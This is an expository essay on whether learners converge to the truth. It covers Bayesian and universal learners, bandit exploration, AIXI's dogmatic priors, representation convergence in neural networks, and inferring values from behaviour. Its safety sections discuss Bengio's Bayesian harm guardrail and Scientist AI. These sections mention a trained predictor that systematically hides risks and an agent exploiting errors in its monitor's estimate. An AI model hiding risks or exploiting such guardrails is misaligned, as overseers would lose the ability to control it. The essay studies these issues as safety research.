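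Hanneke's reasoning has the same form as Reichenbach's. He says that anyone who takes on a task has already assumed it is possible, and may as well use a method that requires no further assumption. His version is an advance because the existence of an optimistically universal learner is far from obvious, whereas Reichenbach's conclusion follows almost immediately from the definition of a limit. But neither version is an adequate justification.

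Too many methods pass the test of converging to the truth. If we add 1,000/n to the share of heads after n tosses, the estimates still converge to the same limit, although they are absurd for the first thousand tosses. Blanchard's method works with any cap of two or more, and it would still work if the learner answered at random for the first trillion rounds.

For an optimistically universal learner, "if any method succeeds, this one will" is true only if "succeeds" means succeeding for every possible labelling. Another method can still do better on a particular labelling. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the labels alternate. Universal learning is impossible on this process, so the guarantee does not apply. Blanchard's learner copies the label of the previous number each time, so it is always wrong after the first round. A learner that predicts alternating labels would be right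 every time.

We also sometimes have something to lose. Someone who can't learn which mushrooms are poisonous would do better not to eat any. Knowing whether learning is possible would help them decide, but Hanneke proved that, with infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine this, even in the limit. The defence gives a reason to prefer a method that works on more processes, but no reason to expect that the method will work.

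### When the data change

Suppose a learner picks its rule in one forest and uses it in another. The same kinds of mushroom are poisonous in both, but some kinds are more common in the second. This change, called distribution shift, affects each guarantee differently.

The PAC bound no longer applies when a rule learned in one forest is used in another. A rule with an error rate of 1 percent in the first forest might make all its mistakes on one species. If that species makes up 1 percent of the mushrooms in the first forest and 60 percent in the second, the rule's error rate rises to 60 percent. If no kind of mushroom is more than ten times as common in the second forest as in the first, the error rate can't rise above 10 percent, but a sample from the first forest can't show whether this is true. The agnostic guarantee has a further problem, because the best rule for one forest may not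 be the best for the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that guarantees for empirical risk minimization extend from i.i.d. data to stationary data, whose statistics stay the same over time, but not much further.

Stone's guarantee can still hold in the limit if the second forest's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the first's. With enough examples from the first forest, a nearest-neighbour method will then approach the lowest possible error rate in the second as well. But convergence can be arbitrarily slow even without a change of forest, so the method may need far more examples than anyone has. If the second forest contains kinds that never grow in the first, even unlimited data from the first may not help.

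A regret bound assumes nothing about the data, so it holds through any change, but it may become worthless. Suppose one expert is right for the first 5,000 days and wrong for the next 5,000, and another expert does the opposite. If no other expert does better, the best record is 50 percent, and a learner that guesses at random has almost no regret. The bound also depends on the learner finding out the right answer every day, which many systems do not once they are in use.

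Optimistically universal learners tolerate any change in the mix of inputs that leaves learning possible. Hanneke's self-adaptive learner does this by using the new inputs without further labels, and he remarks that very few commonly used methods are designed to do the same. But his theorem assumes that the correct label for each input never changes. If a harmless species became poisonous, a learner that received no new labels could not detect the change.

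## Does the guarantee survive when the learner acts?

In most of the examples so far, the learner gets the same data whatever it does. A learner that guesses wrong about a coin still sees the next toss. But a learner that acts partly chooses its own data, because it sees the results of the actions it takes but not of those it doesn't. It can therefore miss the truth because it never collects the evidence.

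### An option that the learner never tries

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. It knows that the safe option pays one unit half the time. The new option pays one unit with probability either 0.6 or 0.3, and the learner considers these equally likely. The new option's expected payoff is therefore 0.45, so a learner that considers only the next payoff picks the safe one. The outcome gives it no information about the new option, so it faces the next choice with the same beliefs. It will pick the safe option forever, and its probability that the new one is better will stay at one half.

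A hundred tries of the new option would almost certainly show which hypothesis is true. But if the learner never tries it, the two hypotheses predict the same data. The learner's behaviour has made them unidentifiable, so Doob's theorem doesn't apply.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A patient learner has a reason to experiment, because finding that the new option yields 0.6 would add 0.1 to every later round. Suppose the learner values each round's payoff at 99 percent of the previous round's. The permanent gain is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 units, while a try loses only 0.2 if the chance is 0.3. Experimenting is therefore well worth it if 0.6 and 0.3 are equally likely.

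Each payoff doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, and each failure multiplies them by 4/7. After seven failures in a row, the odds are about 1 to 50. Even if one more try were sure to reveal the truth, its expected gain would be slightly less than its expected loss, so the learner gives up by this point at the latest. Once it gives up, its odds never change. If the option really pays 0.6, the chance of seven failures at the start is only 0.16 percent. But other sequences also lead the learner to give up, and together they bring the chance of wrongly abandoning the better option above 1 percent.

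The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that a shop experimenting optimally with two prices has a positive probability of settling permanently on the worse one.

The patient learner can work all this out before the first round. If the new option pays 0.3, the learner will almost surely give up on it while its probability for 0.3 is still below 99 percent. The learner can become certain of the truth only if the option pays 0.6 and it never gives up, so it gives itself less than an even chance of ever becoming certain. This is a coherent Bayesian with countably additive probabilities that does not expect to find the truth. Lévy's theorem still holds, but it covers only questions that the learner's evidence eventually settles, and this learner expects to stop collecting the evidence. Its ignorance is not a mistake, because it estimates that gathering more information would lose more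 reward than the information is worth.

### A universal agent with a bad prior

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's mixture to a learner that acts. His agent, AIXI, considers every environment that a program could simulate, including how each one responds to actions. It chooses the actions that maximize its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Like Solomonoff's mixture, it is not computable.

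Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that such an agent's estimate of the reward from its own course of action converges to the truth, with probability 1 under the true environment, but that its estimates for actions it doesn't take need not. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI has this property. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it doesn't.

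Leike and Hutter made the failure more drastic. For any computable way of behaving, however poor, they constructed an imaginary environment that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal mixture predicts while the agent conforms, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. If the agent's prior favours this environment over the ordinary mixture by 100 to 1, the odds stay there for as long as the agent conforms, because both predict the same data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating then has an expected value of at most 1/101. The agent therefore conforms for as long as it expects conforming to earn more than one percent of the maximum.

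Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, this prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The dogmatic prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, including the true one. That was enough for Solomonoff's predictor to converge, and a strange choice of programming language only delayed it. It is not enough for an agent, because the prior can influence an agent forever.

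It is hard to exclude such a prior by a general rule, even if nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind it are unnatural, but an ordinary program needs only about seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic language for the prior above, so a ban on languages that make ordinary programs much longer would not exclude it. Everyday caution can work the same way. Someone who is sure, sometimes correctly, that an untried action would be disastrous will not try it, and so never gets evidence against the belief.

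### The price of trying everything

The obvious remedy is to make the learner explore more than it thinks worthwhile. In Thompson sampling, the learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. With the two options, it would try the new one about half the time at first. If the new option is worse, the tries become rarer but never stop, so the learner almost surely finds the truth under either hypothesis. In general environments, the agent's average shortfall from the best available reward tends to zero under this method. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent, Inq, that explores more when it expects to learn more. With a bounded horizon, Inq becomes optimal in the limit in every computable environment.

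In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent with this guarantee, which covers every computable environment, must try infinitely often any computable course of action that it keeps having the chance to take. Suppose an agent has repeated opportunities to press a red button but only ever presses it five times. A second environment could be identical until the sixth press and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experiences in both environments, so it would never press a sixth time in the second one and never get that reward. It therefore wouldn't be asymptotically optimal there.

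The agent may be unable to recover from some of those actions. If each of infinitely many tries carries at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most about 37 percent for the first hundred tries and about 1 in 23,000 for the first thousand. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, by which they mean that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever. The conclusion holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents known in 2020.

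An agent caught in a trap with no way out still counts as optimal, because the definition compares it with the best policy from its current position, and that policy does just as badly.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) avoids the problem by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is permanent. That assumption is false for many real tasks. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high, and they seem right. The trouble comes from requiring success in every computable environment, including those where pressing the button a sixth time leads to paradise. But an agent that dismisses such environments relies on its prior to decide which experiments are too dangerous, and it can't test that judgment without running the experiments.

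They propose getting the evidence from someone else. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from them. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the chance that it defers tends to zero. The mentor needn't be an expert, but the mentor's policy must be among the agent's hypotheses, and someone must have reason to trust the mentor not to do anything catastrophic. This approach is safer, but it doesn't guarantee that Mentee will find the best policy.

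### Learning about other learners

When the environment contains other learners, the truth about it includes their strategies, which may depend on what they have learned about the first learner. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game against each other repeatedly. They assumed that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Such players learn to predict how the game will go, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem suggests. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

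The assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks, because each player also chooses a best reply to their own beliefs, and the other players' priors have to cover that reply. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose a player who cares only about the next round has a prior that covers every computable strategy and no others. By Putnam's argument, this player's best reply can't be computable, because an opponent could then run the same program to predict each move and win every round. If the opponent has the same kind of prior, it therefore doesn't cover that reply.

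John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the difficulty extends beyond computable strategies. Roughly, in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs cover a varied enough set of strategies, the best replies to those beliefs fall outside the set.

The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output heads with probability above one half, then outputs tails if the answer is "yes" and heads if the answer is "no". Either fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs heads half the time, and there is no contradiction.

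Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used this idea in 2016 to give the first solution for a rich class of strategies. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier version focused on games whose rules the players don't know and had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. They supply the missing proof. Their class contains every computable strategy and best replies to priors over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over this class approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. In unknown games, the proof requires the players to use Thompson sampling, so they must explore, with the risks that Cohen and colleagues describe.

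Wyeth and colleagues also show that a computer can approximate these strategies, though only in the same weak sense as Solomonoff's forecasts. They prove that learners can have consistent beliefs about each other without ruling out the truth. But the proof requires all players to choose strategies from the same class and rely on the same oracle, so it doesn't show that independently designed learners would understand each other.

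### Using convergence to bound the risk of harm

A learner could also use its beliefs only to veto another agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a Bayesian learner can put an upper limit on the true probability that an action will cause harm. They assume that the learner has a countable list of theories that includes the true one, and that the true one has positive prior probability.

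The first result also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that no two theories predict the same distribution. The posterior then converges to the true theory, by Doob's theorem. For each proposed action, the learner multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory and picks the theory with the highest product. Once the true theory has the largest posterior, another theory can have a higher product only if it assigns a higher probability of harm. So from some point on, the selected theory assigns at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does.

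Before that point, the learner can understate the risk. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.2 and gives a 50 percent chance of harm, while a false theory has a posterior of 0.8 and gives a 20 percent chance. The products are 0.10 and 0.16, so the learner selects the false theory, which puts the risk too low. We can't tell from the theorem when this stops happening.

The second result drops the assumption that the data are independent, which an agent's own data would rarely satisfy. Without it, the true theory's posterior may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior does not increase on average, so the chance that this reciprocal ever reaches a hundred times its starting value is at most 1 percent. If the true theory has a prior of 1/1000, its posterior therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of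 never falling below 1/100,000. Roughly, the learner can consider every theory whose posterior is above that level and use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives.

This bound holds from the first observation and doesn't require the learner to converge, so it suits a learner whose data depend on actions. If nobody has tried an action, theories that differ only about its effects keep their relative probabilities, so a plausible theory that predicts harm still counts against that action. But the learner is excessively cautious, because a theory with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can block an action. The designer must also set the cut-off without knowing the true theory's prior probability.

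Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. With a very low cut-off, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a high cut-off, it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. With cut-offs in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all theories. So the provable bound brought no clear practical advantage, even in a world small enough to list every theory.

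They list further obstacles, such as computing the posterior and stopping an agent from exploiting errors in the estimate. They would also like to avoid needing one theory that models everything correctly. That premise may be the hardest to satisfy for a learner that is part of the world it models.

### Scientist AI in 2026

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop a related design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for it. The design's central component, the Predictor, is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data separate "someone claimed x" from "x is true", so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on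 the world. Separate code uses the Predictor's estimates of harm to decide which outputs to release.

The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that systematically hides risks. It groups possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance is then at most C × R.

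The proof is short, but it is difficult to show that C and R are small, which the 2026 paper argues for but doesn't prove. In its example, a Predictor would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the argument that R is small depends on such errors rarely occurring together, and a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause thousands of them at once.

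The 2026 theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's probabilities, which may differ from the true chances, whereas the 2024 results were about harm under the true theory. The theorem limits the probability that training produces a Predictor whose use would be too risky according to the ideal posterior. The paper leaves open whether the data are good enough for that posterior to reflect the real hazards. A simpler result in its appendix is that, with enough computation, the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the ideal posterior. This result also measures safety by that posterior, and it assumes that the ideal system is safe enough.

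The 2026 paper specifies what separating claims from facts must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. *AI Safety* (September 2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection that needs independent checks around it. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

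## Do trained networks converge on a correct model of the world?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers that training gradually tunes to fit data. The convergence theorems for Bayesian and universal learners don't apply to them directly. Many researchers still expect capable networks to end up with a correct model of the world, mainly because of experimental results.

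One version of this claim, popular among AI safety researchers, is the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that very different learners will form many of the same concepts because those concepts are features of the world. For example, people and image-recognition networks both have something like a concept of a tree, and neither has a concept that covers only trees and left shoes. Some supporters hope that human values are a natural abstraction too.

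Only some data determine which concepts a learner will form. Suppose points on a plane come from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. With enough points, any good method can recover the same clouds, because no other set of bell-shaped clouds would produce that pattern. But if the points evenly fill an L shape, one learner may describe it as a tall rectangle with a short one beside its foot, and another as a wide rectangle with a short one on top. Both descriptions fit perfectly, and both would still fit however many points were added. Even for the concept of a tree, two networks trained on different pictures may well classify logs, saplings and plastic Christmas trees differently.

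### Do different networks represent things alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns only from pictures and another only from text.

A network represents a picture as a list of numbers that it computes partway through processing. The numbers in two networks have no common meaning, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network represents as similar. They took pictures with captions and found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language network. They then counted how many of the neighbours matched.

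Language networks that predicted text better agreed more with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks also resembled each other more than the weak ones did. But agreement between vision and language reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched, although chance alone would give about 0.1 of a match.

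Huh and colleagues also proved that convergence happens in an idealized world where every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. In that world, pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do. They considered learners trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity such a learner assigns to two observations comes to reflect how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only text therefore end up with the same similarities.

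The proof depends on the one-to-one match, which real pictures and sentences don't have. Huh and colleagues note that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but hard to photograph. They found that more detailed captions made the two kinds of network more similar, as one would expect if missing information partly explained their differences.

Later work has weakened the evidence for convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to the world. First, they represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises the score expected by chance on many similarity measures. Second, they have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Comparing two 24-layer networks involves 576 pairs of layers, and more pairs make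 a high score by chance more likely.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffled pairs rarely exceed. On measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities, most of the trend disappeared. For one widely used measure, the correlation between a language network's ability and how closely it matches vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better networks increasingly match in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with video.

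### Agreement and accuracy

Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show that they are right. Suppose two learners watch tosses of a fair coin but consider only two possible probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.7. They will come to agree on 0.4, even if one of them starts out favouring 0.7. They agree on a wrong answer because their shared list of hypotheses leaves out the true value, 0.5.

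Networks share more than the world they describe. Many learn from overlapping collections of internet text and pictures and use similar architectures, so they can pick up the same errors. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often want systems that resemble people, and that the available hardware favours some designs. Both factors could make networks converge regardless of what the world is like.

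Several critics accept the measurements but reject the conclusion. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the inference from matching representations to a Platonic reality unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the match may come from spurious correlations. It also describes a more modest reading, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. This seems to be the most that the evidence supports. Finding out whether a network's model is correct requires testing it against the world, preferably in conditions that its training data didn't cover.

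*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that most measurements of convergence concern pictures and text, and that researchers have hardly studied whether networks that predict the results of actions converge in the same way.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain an accurate model of its environment.

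The environment must have finitely many states, and each action must lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must see the full state. A goal can be a sequence of steps, and its depth is the number of steps. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

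The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens more than 30 times in 100 pulls, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens at most 30 times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. We repeat this with other numbers in place of 30 until the agent switches buttons, and the number at which it switches is roughly how often the door opens in 100 pulls.

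If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with probability one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10 percent, the error is at most about 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. Depth matters more than reliability here, since raising the failure rate to 50 percent only raises the bound at a depth of 101 to 0.10.

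The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound at a depth of 101 and a 10 percent failure rate is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. The agent may have learned almost nothing about a rare accident. At a depth of 1, the theorem gives no useful bound, and Richens and colleagues proved that none exists for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

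They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

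This is a strong result about what competence requires, but it isn't a convergence theorem, because it assumes an agent that already succeeds in the true environment and doesn't show that training will produce one. Richens and colleagues note that if we assume only that the agent acts competently by the standards of its own model, the same method recovers that model, which may be false. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, and it leaves some causal questions open. If two quantities always change together, an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which affects the other.

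### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Developers train many networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, and the theorem doesn't cover this kind of training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether such a network learns the law behind its data. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would go next. The network had 109 million parameters. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

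Newton's law of gravitation explains these orbits by a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. To see whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict forces. For our own solar system, they gave it 1 percent of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions instead, the search found Newton's law all five times.

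For the formula test, Vafa and colleagues supplied two true forces from each test system. These should have been enough to determine the effect of the masses, even if the network couldn't learn a light planet's mass from its orbit because the mass hardly affects it. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and that network did no better.

In the board game Othello, a transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time. Vafa and colleagues then gave positions arbitrary labels and briefly trained the network to predict them. They checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. It scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, almost the same as a transformer with no earlier training on Othello. The network seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. The boards it reconstructed often had some pieces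 wrong but exactly the right legal moves.

Training had taught the transformer something about the board, though. When the new task was to judge which colour had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 96 percent of the time and the untrained one 75 percent. The experiments show that accurate prediction is weak evidence that a network will generalize according to the true state of the world, but they don't show that this network learned only surface patterns.

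### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with the planets to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. They gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

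What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, a network's internal numbers encoded the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. With only two positions, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian model and the second a Newtonian one, after Kepler, who described the orbits, and Newton, who explained them.

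The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Its model wasn't false, since a lone planet does follow an ellipse. It would go wrong if a second star passed by, but nothing in the training data penalized it for that. The Newtonian model emerged because the designers restricted the network to recent positions, knowing that the laws of mechanics work that way. That restriction is an assumption in the design, though a modest one compared with building in the law of gravitation.

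### Tests on current models

Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 language models the positions of planets in five solar systems and ten of the 450 forces in each system. The models mostly predicted the other forces badly. But the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, the test was small, and much stronger models have since appeared.

In November, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) published a more demanding test of current models in *Unsatz*. Each of its 80 tasks is a simulated system with hidden workings. In one, two populations of microbes seem to compete directly, but each lives on a hidden resource that the other depletes. The model runs experiments within a limited budget and proposes equations, and a separate program fits the numbers in them. The final equations must then predict the results of unseen experiments with more extreme starting conditions, new interventions and much longer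 runs. Most tasks count as solved only if the prediction error is less than a tenth of the system's own variation.

GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while seven other models solved between 17 and 24. This is real success at finding models of these systems that work outside the conditions that produced the data. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 of the 64 systems without randomness, while all the older methods together solved 14.

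In most of the failed investigations (268 of 490), the model had collected enough data to fit the true equations if it had proposed them. Models also tended to keep revisions that fitted the existing data better over those that made better predictions. In one case, a DeepSeek model reduced its error on the data by 76 percent between its first and last attempts, but its final equations gave very inaccurate predictions for larger starting populations.

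Ji and colleagues sensibly chose to score predictions instead of formulas, but this means that a pass doesn't show that a model has identified the true law. Of the 230 sets of equations that passed, 224 contained different terms from the true ones, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. Some of these may be the same law in another form, and others may be only close approximations.

The test is easier than science in that the true system can always be written in the language the models use, but harder in that the models couldn't run code of their own.

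Evidence on other kinds of systems is also mixed. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which video generators imitated similar cases from their training instead of applying physical principles, even at large scale. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested three leading models' reasoning in worlds with different laws, such as one where force equals mass times velocity. In the hardest world, which changed the laws in four areas of physics, the models had trouble with quantitative calculations.

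### A preference for simple functions

Large networks could fit their training data in countless ways, most of which would fail on new data. One explanation for why they often do well is a bias towards simple functions, which Mingard and colleagues found in networks with random settings. In the experiment, as Sterkenburg describes it, each network took a list of yes-or-no inputs and answered yes or no.

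With seven binary inputs, there are 128 possible cases and 2¹²⁸ possible yes-or-no functions. If all the functions were equally likely, learning the answers to 64 cases would reveal nothing about the other 64, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. But in the random networks, a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit needed to describe it, so a function with a description 20 bits shorter was about a million times as likely.

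If training keeps this preference, a network that fits the data will usually learn one of the simpler functions that fit. Sterkenburg lists a 2025 paper by Andrew Wilson among recent work that draws on Solomonoff's theory to understand deep learning.

A preference for simple functions helps only if the truth is simple too. Suppose all pale mushrooms are edible except for one rare species. "Pale mushrooms are edible" is simpler than the true rule, and it fits any sample that doesn't include the exception. A network trained on such a sample with a strong preference for simple functions will confidently classify the rare species as edible, which could be a fatal mistake, and a stronger preference won't prevent it.

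What counts as simple also depends on the learner. The planetary networks came to model orbits with either ellipses or forces, depending on how much of each orbit's past they received as input, although the same law governed every orbit. So physical laws that look simple to physicists may not be simple for a given network.

The success of neural networks is good evidence that their biases suit much of the data people have given them. Huh and colleagues suggest that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simplicity, which would make them converge on the same solution. That may be right, but a shared bias would lead them to the same answer whether or not it was true. In the mushroom example, every network would classify the rare species as safe to eat.

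## Can human values be recovered from human behaviour?

A learning system has to infer what a person wants from evidence such as what the person does, because nobody observes wants directly. Its mistakes about wants may therefore never show up in the data, whereas a mistake about which mushrooms are poisonous can show up when somebody falls ill. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

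Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the system works out how to act. In the inverse problem, the system observes someone's actions and tries to work out the reward function.

### Rewards as hypotheses

The Bayesian version resembles learning the bias of a coin, with reward functions R as the hypotheses. The learner also needs a choice model, which states how likely each action is for a person with a given reward function. After seeing actions a₁ to aₙ, its posterior is

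P(R | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | R) × … × P(aₙ | R).

The best-known choice model is Boltzmann rationality. If Q(a) is the value of option a, counting its later consequences, the person picks a with probability

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is better by 1, the person picks it 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 95 percent of the time when β is 3. When β is 0, the person chooses at random.

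If people choose this way, and different reward functions lead to different choices, the learner converges much as the coin learner does. But the choice model is an assumption, and it can be badly wrong in ways the data never reveal.

### A dessert taken from habit

Suppose a canteen offers dessert or fruit every day. One customer values fruit 1 unit more than dessert, but takes dessert nine days in ten out of habit. A system considers two reward functions, one that values dessert 1 unit more than fruit and one that values fruit 1 unit more than dessert. It starts by treating them as equally likely, and it models the customer's choices using the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

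Each dessert multiplies the odds of "prefers dessert" by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each piece of fruit divides them by the same factor. The odds are about 3,000 to 1 after nine desserts in ten days, and about 26 billion to 1 after 27 desserts in thirty days. The system grows more certain of the opposite of the truth. Since the habit has nothing to do with the customer's preference, a system with the right choice model would have stayed at even odds.

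The model predicts dessert on 73 percent of days, but the customer takes it on 90 percent, so a check of the kind Gelman and Shalizi recommend would find a problem. Letting the system estimate β as well would correct the prediction but not the error about what the customer wants. With β at about 2.2, the model predicts 90 percent and passes the check despite that error.

### Opposite values, identical behaviour

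Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system can't avoid this by learning both the choice model and the rewards from behaviour alone. Their "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. They suppose the system already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn from watching. It then has to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

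At least three absurd ways of doing so fit perfectly:

- The person is perfectly rational, and the reward is 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option, and the reward is the negative of the one above.
- The person has a fixed pattern of behaviour that ignores rewards, and the reward is zero everywhere.

On these accounts the canteen customer wants dessert on exactly the days they take it, or hates it on exactly those days, or wants nothing at all. Every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The hypotheses are therefore not identifiable, even if we observe the person in more environments. If the system must act without knowing which reward function is right, any policy it chooses will fall short on some reward function by at least half as much as the worst possible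 policy could.

A natural reply is that the system should prefer simple explanations, as Solomonoff's learner does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair.

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three absurd pairs. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
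3. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. So any sensible account of a person has an opposite that is about equally simple.
4. An account that people would find sensible is probably much more complicated than the absurd ones.

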